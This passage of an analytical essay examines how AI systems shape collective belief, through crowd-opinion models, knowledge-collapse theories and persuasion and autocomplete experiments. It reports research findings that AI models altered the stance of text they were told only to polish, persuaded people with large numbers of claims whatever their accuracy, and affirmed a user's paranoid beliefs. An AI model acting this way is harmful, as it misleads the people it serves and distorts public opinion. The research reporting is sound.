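The owner's power over Grokipedia is clearest in the way xAI stopped updating its roughly six million articles without announcing it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no article that had changed after 24 April, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting for a decision when they published in August. In the entry for SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, they found no mention that it had sold shares to the public on 12 June. The public log had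 also become unreliable, since it listed some corrections as rejected although Grok had accepted them and the text appeared to include them. DiResta and Robertson don't know whether xAI was preparing a new version or had lost interest.

Grokipedia is far from dominating what people believe. DiResta and Robertson report an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026. They also cite a March analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, about 1.4% of Wikipedia's roughly 25 million. Most of Grokipedia's citations appeared in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, whose owners have far more influence over what people read than the owner of any encyclopedia.

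### Ruled by things without minds

The social-technology view works best as an answer to people who expect a machine to develop a mind and take over. It is a weaker answer to people who fear losing control, because markets and bureaucracies have ruled people without having minds, as Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge. They write that such systems look monstrous to those they harm and have displaced older, more intimate ways of living. They recall that in Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved. Officials gave the orders, so people were still in charge, but false summaries helped turn their policy into a catastrophe.

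The computer scientist Danny Hillis makes the more radical claim that large organisations already have goals of their own. In *Emergences* (2019), he describes companies and nation states as hybrids of technology and people, and argues that their goals don't quite match those of their founders, shareholders, employees or customers. His example is Facebook, which helped conspiracy groups to form because of how its business worked, though no one there, including Mark Zuckerberg, had decided that it should.

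Hillis also explains how machines remove a source of judgement from such hybrids. Employees could once ignore a senseless or unkind company policy, though no rule told them to. A clerk at a gas company, say, might cancel a late fee for a man whose wife had just died. If the policy is built into software that has no button for cancelling fees, she can't help him.

Hillis's theoretical argument is weaker. He takes Ashby's law of requisite variety to mean that a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls, so no individual could control a large company. But a controller only needs enough responses to control the outcomes it cares about. A driver controls a car's speed with two pedals, though the engine has far more states than her feet. A government that wants a factory to stop dumping mercury doesn't have to understand everything the factory does. Hillis may still be right that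 nobody controls a large company completely.

Gopnik, who later co-wrote the *Science* paper with Farrell, was in the room and objected that people had become healthier and had fewer accidents under these organisations, and that a company's goals need not conflict with people's goals. Hillis replied that the issue was the balance of power, and that technology had lately done more for large companies than for the individuals who try to influence them. Gopnik's point is a good reply to the claim that rule by organisations must be bad, but it doesn't show that people were in charge, since they can benefit from an organisation without controlling it. David Runciman accepts both points in *The Handover* (2023): people have built artificial versions of themselves for centuries to make life safer and healthier, and it has worked, but they can't be sure of keeping them under control.

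The comparison with earlier technologies therefore helps settle whether AI is an agent, but leaves open whether people will keep directing their societies. Earlier hybrids also needed people at every desk. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could replace a bureaucracy, because officials constantly weigh goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, America's Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help, and no formula could determine how much of one was worth how much of the other. This is a convincing reason to think that software would do the job badly. It gives much less reason to think that people won't hand the job to software anyway, as the invented town did with its planning program for ten years.

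Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies with language models will be harder to control than their critics fear or supporters hope. They also expect people to have trouble describing what such systems do to them, as the Chicago farmers did with the grain grades. That would make it harder to organise the kind of long campaign that tempered print and markets.

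## How much one widely consulted source can decide what a crowd believes

Heylighen, Schneider, Kulveit, Farrell and their co-authors disagree on four points: how much AI influences people's conclusions, whether human variety survives, whether people still contribute to the joint result, and whether they could withdraw if they wanted to. On the first, Heylighen was reassured that people can ignore advice. But people who are free to ignore a source may still end up with beliefs that come mostly from it. Researchers have had simple mathematical models of this process for about fifty years.

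### How a crowd averages its opinions

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a way for people to reach agreement. Everyone starts with an opinion and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of their own opinion and other people's. Suppose a baker, a teacher and a ferryman guess that the river will rise by 1, 2 and 3 metres. Each gives half the weight to their own guess and a quarter to each of the others. After one round their guesses are 1.75, 2 and 2.25 metres, and after two rounds 1.94, 2 and 2.06. The guesses converge on 2 metres, and each person's first guess contributes a third of that answer.

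That third is each person's influence, the share of the final consensus that comes from their first opinion. If all three gave half the weight to the ferryman and a quarter to each of the others, they would settle on 2.25 metres, and the ferryman's influence would be a half. Influence can also be indirect. A hydrologist whom only the mayor reads can have a lot of influence if everyone listens to the mayor.

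The people in DeGroot's model are naive, since they never ask whether two friends heard the same story from the same source, but they can still arrive at the truth. Golub and Jackson (2010) proved, in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, that the opinions in a large crowd converge to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks to nothing as the crowd grows. The proof assumes that people's first opinions have independent errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, so the errors cancel when no one has much influence. If one newspaper keeps an influence of 5% however many readers there are, 5% of its error stays in the consensus permanently. A prominent group can distort the consensus in the same way. How quickly people reach agreement doesn't affect whether they agree on the truth.

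A popular AI system could break this condition, because each user may keep giving it the same share of attention even as the number of users grows.

### One source that learns slowly

The simplest version of the problem has two groups. People have an average opinion *p*, and an AI source has an opinion *s*. In every round, people give a share *a* of their weight to the source and the rest to each other. Developers retrain the source in every round, so that a share *b* of its new opinion comes from people and the rest from its old opinion:

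new *p* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *as*

new *s* = (1 − *b*)*s* + *bp*

If one substitutes these into *bp* + *as*, the total comes out the same after every round. Once people and source agree on some value *c*, that total is (*a* + *b*)*c*. The source's first opinion therefore makes up a share of the consensus equal to

*a*/(*a* + *b*)

Suppose people give the source a tenth of their weight, so *a* = 0.1. If the source learns from people equally fast (*b* = 0.1), its influence is 50%. If it learns a fifth as fast (*b* = 0.02), its influence is 83%. If nobody retrains it (*b* = 0), its influence is 100%, even though people never give it more than a tenth of their weight. The number of people doesn't appear in the formula, so a billion users would be no better protected than a hundred.

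These are long-run figures, and many decisions are made sooner. With *a* = 0.1 and no retraining, the source accounts for 27% of people's average opinion after three rounds and 65% after ten. If the town on the tidal river votes on its barrier after three rounds of talk, residents' own views will still account for most of the average opinion.

The formula also doesn't specify where the source's first opinion came from. A language model learns from human writing, so part of its 83% influence belongs to people who wrote before its training, as Farrell and colleagues would point out. The people talking now have still lost most of their influence, so the town will be slow to notice if the river has changed since those earlier writers described it.

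People have a good defence, which is to keep some weight on what they saw for themselves. Suppose everyone always gives a share *k* to their own first evidence and divides the rest as before, with a tenth of it going to a source that never changes. The source's share of the average opinion is then

*a*(1 − *k*)/(*k* + *a*(1 − *k*))

If people reserve a fifth of the weight for their own evidence, the source's influence drops from 100% to 29%. If they reserve only a twentieth, it drops to 66%. People like the retired lock-keeper who remembers that the harbour office moved the tide gauge can limit the source's influence without winning every argument, as long as they keep giving their own memories some weight after hearing everyone else.

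### The cost in accuracy

A source can have a lot of influence and do no harm if it is right. To see how right it has to be, suppose 10,000 people estimate the height of the next flood. Their errors are unbiased and independent, and each has a variance (the average squared error) of 1. If everyone counts equally, the variance of the crowd's average is 1/10,000. Now give a fifth of the final weight to one source that is no better than a single person:

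0.2² × 1 + 0.8²/10,000 ≈ 0.040

That is the variance one would get from averaging about 25 independent people. The crowd has lost almost all the benefit of its size.

A better source does less damage. If a source has a fifth of the weight and its error variance is a hundredth of a person's, it is as accurate as 100 people combined, and the crowd does as well as about 2,150 independent people. That is still worse than the crowd would do without the source. The best weight for this source is about 1%, and any weight above about 2% makes the crowd less accurate. At a fifth of the weight, a source improves the result only if it is as accurate as about 1,100 people combined.

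This example understates how much an AI can help, because it assumes that people's errors are independent, and they rarely are. Neighbours read the same newspaper and remember the same flood. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of just 0.01, the crowd of 10,000 is only as accurate as about 99 independent people. Adding a source with a hundredth of a person's error variance and a fifth of the total weight raises that number to about 146, provided its errors are unrelated to theirs. A crowd that already thinks alike can therefore gain from a good outside source, as long as that source didn't learn everything from the same newspaper.

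### Knowledge collapse and an October headline

In these examples people's opinions change but the knowledge available to them stays the same. In 2024 Peterson used the term "knowledge collapse" for a process in which the available knowledge shrinks. As *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises the mechanism, language models tend to produce what is typical of their training data, so people who use them meet mostly typical ideas, and what those people write then goes into the training data of later models.

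Suppose 70 of every 100 books about an old war blame trade and 30 blame religion, and a language model always gives the more common explanation. In each generation, a fifth of authors repeat the model's answer, and the rest blame trade or religion in the same proportions as the existing books. The number blaming religion falls from 30 in every 100 to 24 in the next generation and to about 3 after ten generations, though nobody has found any evidence against that explanation. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that the knowledge that stays easy to find also influences which topics the public considers important.

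A widely consulted AI system can shape what a crowd believes even if people write every word. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article without its help. Programs that detect AI text would not flag the article, so counts of machine-written pages would exclude it. People did something similar when they all relied on Google's top results, but AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

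The idea reached a wide audience on 2 October, when TechRadar published Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026), which reported that a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse. A week earlier, the University of Copenhagen had presented the underlying study in a press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). For that study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 language models. They used software to break the answers into 70 million separate claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and measured how varied the groups were.

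The measure of variety, which ecologists use for species, gives an effective number of claims. If a model makes four claims equally often, the number is 4. If it makes one of them 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the number is 1.8. Every system was less varied than the top 40 Google results. According to the press release, the gap was at least 18.7% even for GPT-5, the most varied model. Few people read 40 web pages about anything, so switching from search to a model might not narrow one person's reading by that much. But the comparison is reasonable for a collective, because its members click on different pages.

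The study gives the headline little support. Wright and colleagues measured what models write but did not test whether people's knowledge shrinks or whether later models learn from the result. They also found that variety increased substantially over three years of model releases, the opposite of what a vicious cycle would produce. They call the increase "a positive counter to recent work positing knowledge collapse".

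### An AI that learns from the people it advises

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the loop between people and a retrained AI in more detail by adding one AI system to DeGroot's model. The AI has no evidence of its own, and its first answer is a weighted average of what people believe. It therefore can't add new errors, but it can change how much each person's evidence counts.

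Suppose two-thirds of a town live on the hill and the rest by the quay, and everyone has an equally good idea of how often the river floods. If people are five times as likely to talk to someone from their own part of town as to someone from the other, the hill has 76% of the influence instead of its fair 67%. Now everyone gives a tenth of their weight to an AI system, and its developers replace half of its answer in each round. The hill's influence rises to 80% if it has 90% of the training weight, but falls to 73% if the training weight matches the population, so the same system can reduce the imbalance or make it worse. For two groups of these sizes that rely on the AI equally, Acemoglu and colleagues' results imply that the system always does harm once the hill has more than 80% of the training weight.

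Giving extra weight to the quay, the minority group, isn't a safe remedy. When people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight improves learning if the groups are moderately separated, but it overcorrects if they mix freely and also fails if they hardly talk.

Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem is about how fast an AI is retrained. They ask whether a developer could choose training weights that would improve learning in a whole range of societies, without knowing exactly how divided people are or how much they rely on the AI. A range of such weights exists if retraining is slow enough. If it is too fast, there is practically none, because the AI keeps feeding people's current distortions back to them. Faster learning from people reduced the source's influence in the two-group example, but that source started with errors of its own, which learning from people diluted. When a source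 only repeats people, learning from them faster makes it repeat their latest mistakes.

The theorem sets a very demanding test, because the weights must work for every level of reliance, from almost none to almost total, in both groups at once. A system could fail that test and still help most real towns.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one system for everybody with local systems, each of which learns about one topic from the people who know it and mostly influences those same people. Local systems improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one. This result comes partly from the model's set-up. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, which the crowd averages in as if it were evidence, so a system that learns only from informed people has an advantage. The result is still a reason to want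 local sources, such as a newspaper with its own reporter, as well as a general-purpose chatbot.

### Mistaking an echo for confirmation

A feedback loop can also make people too sure of themselves. Suppose a woman tells her chatbot that the tide gauge reads low. The chatbot's developers later retrain it on users' conversations, and it tells her that the gauge may read low. She takes this as a second opinion and repeats the claim with more confidence, and her more confident version is included in the next round of training.

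Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turn this into a model with one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people, who never talk to each other. Everyone estimates the same unknown quantity and makes a fresh, imperfect measurement in every round. The adviser combines what people tell it and sends the result back. People don't realise that their own views are already in it. If λ₁ is how much the adviser trusts each person's stated confidence and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the adviser's, the group locks in to a false belief whenever

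(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction between each person and the shared source is enough for accidents in the earliest rounds to decide what everybody believes. New measurements don't correct this, because each adds a fixed amount of evidence while double counting multiplies confidence. With trust of 0.2 in each direction, confidence roughly doubles every round, so after ten rounds it has grown about a thousandfold, while each person has made only ten measurements.

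With a billion users, the condition looks easy to meet if the adviser treats each user as a separate witness. If developers instead make it treat the whole crowd as one witness, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), and lock-in requires people to trust the adviser more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows, so the condition doesn't hold automatically in huge groups.

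One of two tests of the idea was a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people and also an authority that summarised their views. On each of four political topics, opinions bunched together near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but a language model told to trust an authority may defer to it far more than a person would.

Qiu and colleagues also analysed about 740,000 real conversations from a public ChatGPT site, looking for sudden changes when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Over the longer term, variety fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures showed declines, but only two were statistically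 significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems fair. They don't know why the downturns occurred, and the timing alone can't show that a model learned users' beliefs and repeated them back to users.

### Why people might stop finding things out

Every defence so far depends on people having evidence of their own. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) give a reason to think that good AI advice would leave people with less of it. Someone who reads about investing learns how bonds work and how much risk she can stand. Her understanding of bonds adds a little to what her community knows, but nobody pays her for that. If an AI agent tells her which investments suit her, she has less reason to read. The community's knowledge then goes out of date faster than people renew it, which makes further study less useful for everybody.

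The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to incentives, which Acemoglu and colleagues measure by the elasticity of effort. At an elasticity of 1, a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by 10%, while at 4 it cuts effort by about a third. In their model, when the elasticity is above 4, shared knowledge dwindles to nothing once it drops below a tipping point. If the AI's advice is also accurate enough, knowledge collapses from any starting level. Below 4 there is no such collapse, but better advice still reduces shared knowledge. In both cases people are best off with AI of moderate accuracy. The MIT Stone Center concludes in a summary that governments might need a temporary moratorium on AI agents, if knowledge has fallen too low, and then a permanent cap on their accuracy.

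That is a drastic policy to rest on this model. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity and that the cap would be politically infeasible. The threshold of 4 also depends on the model's particular equations, so a measured value of 3 or 5 would not settle the matter. The model predicts total collapse only if it also assumes that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge and that AI produces no general knowledge itself. The second assumption is hard to accept as realistic, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI's part in designing new proteins. When they let AI generate some knowledge without people, the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none.

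Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model replaces each generation with an identical new one. In reality, generations overlap, and people differ in how much they like to learn. Leaving out the overlap matters less than Robbins suggests, because shared knowledge still passes from one generation to the next in the model. Leaving out the differences between people may matter more, because a few thousand people who would study river tides without reward could keep the subject alive after everyone else had stopped.

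The first step of the argument has some support. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline fits the prediction that people contribute less when AI answers them privately, but it is far from a collapse.

### Rival systems, distrust and fresh evidence

Most of these models have a single AI source, but people can choose among several. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) makes the case for variety in its title, and the flood example shows how much it could help. Suppose five sources, each no better than a person, share the fifth of the weight that one source had before. If their errors are independent, the crowd is worth about 124 people instead of 25. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is worth about 42, and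 if all five make the same mistakes, it is worth 25 again. Competition between companies therefore helps only to the extent that their systems make different errors, which experiments would have to measure.

Trusting a source less may not reduce its long-run influence if people give no weight to their own evidence. In that case, halving the weight they give an unchanging source leaves its long-run influence at 100%, though it takes about twice as long to get there. If they give their own evidence a fifth of the weight, the same halving reduces the source's influence from 29% to 17%. General distrust also makes people ignore good advice along with bad, so being able to tell which answers to doubt matters more.

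Fresh evidence has more effect in some models than in others. In Acemoglu and Lin's model, nobody learns anything new from the world after the start, and in Qiu's, the measurements come too slowly to overcome the echo. The example of the books about the old war is more hopeful. Suppose a fifth of authors still copy the language model, but a tenth go back to the archives and divide 70 to 30 between trade and religion, as before. The religious explanation then levels off at 10 books in every 100 instead of disappearing.

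Someone has to find things out firsthand, though, and copying is easier. Biologists call a version of this problem Rogers' paradox. Copiers do well while most others learn for themselves, but as copying spreads, the copied information becomes outdated, until copiers do no better than anyone else. The population then gains nothing from being able to copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and others in which people could also learn from an AI that followed the population's average belief. The paradox remained, but disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed could override the AI and learn for themselves.

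That remedy works only where people find out that an answer was wrong. A driver wrongly told that a bridge is open will find out on reaching it, but a town that has accepted a bad estimate of a once-in-a-century flood may not find out for decades.

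## What experiments show about AI's influence on belief and variety

The mathematics of crowds depends on two numbers that experiments have to measure: how far an AI shifts the views of the person who reads it, and how often AIs shift different people's views in the same direction, so that their errors don't cancel out. Researchers can now measure the first quite well, at least over an hour or so, but they know much less about the second.

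### Fourteen minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with very strong human persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to.

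Fifty-six of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of those were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 87 persuaders were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table gives each group's average effect in points, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

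| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

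Slowing the AI down made much more difference. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

The advantage therefore seems to come from the number of claims and to depend little on whether they are true. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This weakens the hope that unreliable sources will lose influence because people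 notice their mistakes.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The average gift was about 7p higher after a conversation with a canvasser than after an unrelated chat, and about 21p higher after a conversation with the AI.

Most of this influence faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after their conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A new offer of £1 after about four and a half months showed no remaining effect on donations.

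If the effect fades steadily, a drop from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months is a loss of about 17% a month. If someone had such a conversation every month and the effects added up, their opinion would eventually stay more than 60 points from where it started. That is far too much to believe, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, but no experiment has shown which. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things they would like to study next. They also point out that 14 minutes of someone's attention is hard to get without paying for it.

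### Software that finishes people's sentences

People more often let software suggest their next words than ask a chatbot to argue them out of their opinions. In an early experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Five hundred independent readers judged that these participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and the participants' own answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

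Members of the same group, including Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell University, have since run two more experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. As they typed, some saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could accept with the tab key. Afterwards, the people who saw these suggestions favoured the tests more than people who had written alone, by nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

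Half a point is an eighth of the range of a 1-to-5 scale. In the short run, a few slanted suggestions moved people about as far as 15 minutes of deliberate argument did in Hackenburg and colleagues' work. The topics and questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the suggestions clearly had more than a minor influence.

About 30% of those who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted too. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had less effect than the suggestions. In the second experiment, 1,097 people stated their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw slanted suggestions moved away from their earlier answers, while the control group did not. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable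 and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how an AI assistant's suggestions can change a writer's mind even when she rejects them. The researchers interviewed 19 people while playing back recordings of how they had written with a slanted assistant, and analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before writers had worked out what they thought. Instead of searching their memory for an example, writers read the assistant's example and decided whether they agreed with it. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly.

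The writers felt fully in control because they could edit or delete anything. Heylighen argues that people can ignore advice, and these writers could, but the assistants still influenced them. However, the assistants in these experiments took sides much more openly than most products do. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues also didn't measure whether the change lasted for weeks, and the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found gives some reason to doubt that it would.

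AI can also change the opinion someone expresses before it reaches the reader. Researchers at Oxford asked language models from several companies to improve social media posts on contested topics. Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* reports that the models shifted the stance of posts even when told to preserve their meaning. The edits tended to favour gun control and the legalisation of marijuana, and to oppose the death penalty and atheism. The researchers then simulated the spread of such posts through networks based on real data from X and Facebook, and opinions gradually shifted. The models did make these edits, but the shift in public opinion happened only in the simulation, where the researchers set how readily people change their minds.

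### Whether a warning helps

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some of their writers beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither affected how far opinions moved. Warnings helped more in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where people classified items with the help of an AI that made systematic mistakes. In two of its three experiments, people who had been warned copied fewer of the mistakes. In the third, warned people still followed bad suggestions while the AI was advising them, but they were less likely to repeat its bias when they later worked alone.

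The difference may lie in what people can check. Someone classifying items can look at an item again and judge it for herself. Someone writing about the death penalty has nothing comparable to look at, and she may already be thinking about the AI's argument by the time she discounts it.

Warnings that appeal to party loyalty can make AI less persuasive on political topics, though that isn't always an improvement. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to move them towards the view most academic economists hold. Half had first read that the system's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, so if the economists are right, it also helped people keep a mistaken view.

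### A small bias that grows on its way through a machine

The persuasion experiments start with an AI told to take a side. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) starts instead with a slight human error. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time.

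Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. When they instead trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it chose "sad" every time. Those answers were unrelated to the faces, so the program could match the most answers by always choosing the more common one. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same 3-point tilt towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. Programs of this kind therefore exaggerate a bias most when people's judgements are inconsistent, which is presumably also when people most want advice.

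Next, a new group of people did the task with the program's help. They gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change their own. When the two disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers, given before seeing the program's, also began to change. They chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before using the program and 56.3% of the time while using it, rising to 61.4% by the end of 300 trials.

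When the researchers replaced the program with people, the bias didn't grow. People who had studied the first group's answers chose "sad" 54.8% of the time, statistically no different from the first group's rate, and participants who then learned from these people didn't become more biased. Participants also picked up less of the program's bias when they thought it was another person.

This experiment is good evidence that a machine can add bias that people wouldn't have added on their own. It is weaker evidence that the bias would keep growing, because it had only three stages and nobody retrained the program on the last group's answers. The program was also small and learned a single task, whereas developers train language models on much more varied material and then correct them.

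A machine can change what people already think as well as reinforce it. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose personality traits for men and women after reading advice that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or did neither. Advice that challenged the stereotypes reversed people's choices. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgements. People seem to learn from the machine whatever its bias, so an unbiased one could correct a great many small errors at once.

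### A million and a half real conversations

Participants in experiments know they are being studied, and they don't choose the topics they discuss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week of December 2025. They looked for signs of "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation could distort someone's picture of reality, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values.

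Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. In a typical case, a user described ordinary events as proof that people were watching him, and the chatbot agreed in capital letters. When milder cases were included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

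Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, rather than just being at risk of one, in 0.048% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because most people who act on bad advice don't come back to report it. The ratings are also rough. Another version of Claude produced them, and although over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, the scale has only four levels. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, though the findings don't make its product look good.

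Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which is a problem for companies that train their systems partly on users' approval. Among conversations with user feedback, such cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the chatbot changed, its users changed, or only the kind of person who leaves feedback changed.

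These conversations may badly harm the people in them without moving society towards any one belief. If a chatbot persuades one person that his colleagues are plotting against him and another that she is a prophet, their beliefs haven't converged. Collective beliefs are more at risk from a slant that appears in everyone's answers but is too small to notice, like the one the Oxford researchers found in edited posts. Sharma and colleagues weren't looking for such a slant, and a search for severe cases in single conversations would miss it.

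### Similar words and similar thoughts

According to Heylighen, a global brain depends on differences between people, so if AI makes people more alike, it weakens the global brain even when it helps each person.

In 2024, Doshi and Hauser published an experiment with 293 writers, some of whom could get story ideas from AI. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly, but those stories were also more alike. Each writer who used AI benefited and so had a reason to keep using it, even though the collection as a whole became less varied. The effect may be modest, though. In 2026, de Rooij and Biskjaer found a small effect in a meta-analysis of 19 studies, which is a better guide than a single experiment.

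Similar stories can come from people who think differently, and similar sentences are even weaker evidence that people think alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) compared texts before and after language models polished them, as part of a project that covered more than 880,000 texts. The models kept the core content but reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21 to 50%, which means the typical distance from the average fell by about 11 to 29%. The models also strengthened patterns typical of dominant groups and weakened others, so a polished text reveals less about who wrote it.

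*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models distort the meaning of people's writing as well as its style. The researchers asked models to revise essays that people had written in 2021. The models changed the meaning significantly, even when asked only to correct the grammar. Their changes were larger than those people had made when revising the same essays, and mostly went in the same direction, while the human changes varied. In a separate experiment with human writers, heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer.

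The two findings can both be true, because a text can keep its subject and most of its points while its position changes. Suppose a resident of the town on the tidal river writes to the council that the barrier is a waste of money and will kill the fishing. If an AI system corrects her spelling and smooths her sentences, the council can no longer guess her age or schooling, but it still knows that she objects. If the system turns her letter into a balanced account of costs and benefits, the council counts one fewer objector. Across 900 letters, that could change what the council thinks the town wants.

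Her own opinion might not change, since a person can write a neutral letter without being neutral. But the autocomplete experiments suggest that people's opinions move towards what they have just written, or nearly written.

Science depends on people disagreeing about which work is good, and AI may already be changing how they express that disagreement. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at a recent AI conference where language models had written 21% of the peer reviews. Those reviews focused less on the clarity and significance of the research, and their scores averaged one point higher. Reviewers who have AI write their reviews may be less demanding anyway, so the AI may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the conference filtered papers less strictly than it appeared to.

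Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence concerns vocabulary. For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek had language models continue news articles in 34 languages, identified the words most typical of the models, and tracked a selection of them in real news over time. The paper reports both convergence between languages and uptake in news writing. If journalists in dozens of countries came to favour the same words because language models use them often, that would be a remarkable form of homogenisation.

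But word counts can't show that they have. Words that AI systems use heavily can become more common in newspapers because journalists pick them up from chatbots or because chatbots write some of the articles. The audit that Visokay and colleagues cite found AI text in American newspapers, so the second explanation probably accounts for at least part of any such trend. Newspapers can change in this way even if the people who work there talk and think as they did before.

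Laboratory experiments can isolate AI's effect better than population trends can, but they cover less. Doshi and Hauser compared writers with and without AI, but only on one task. A count of words in the news covers years and countries but can't show what caused the change. Nobody has yet followed a large population for years and shown that AI made its beliefs more alike. The nearest attempt, Qiu and colleagues' analysis of ChatGPT conversations, gave mixed results.

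### How alike the models are

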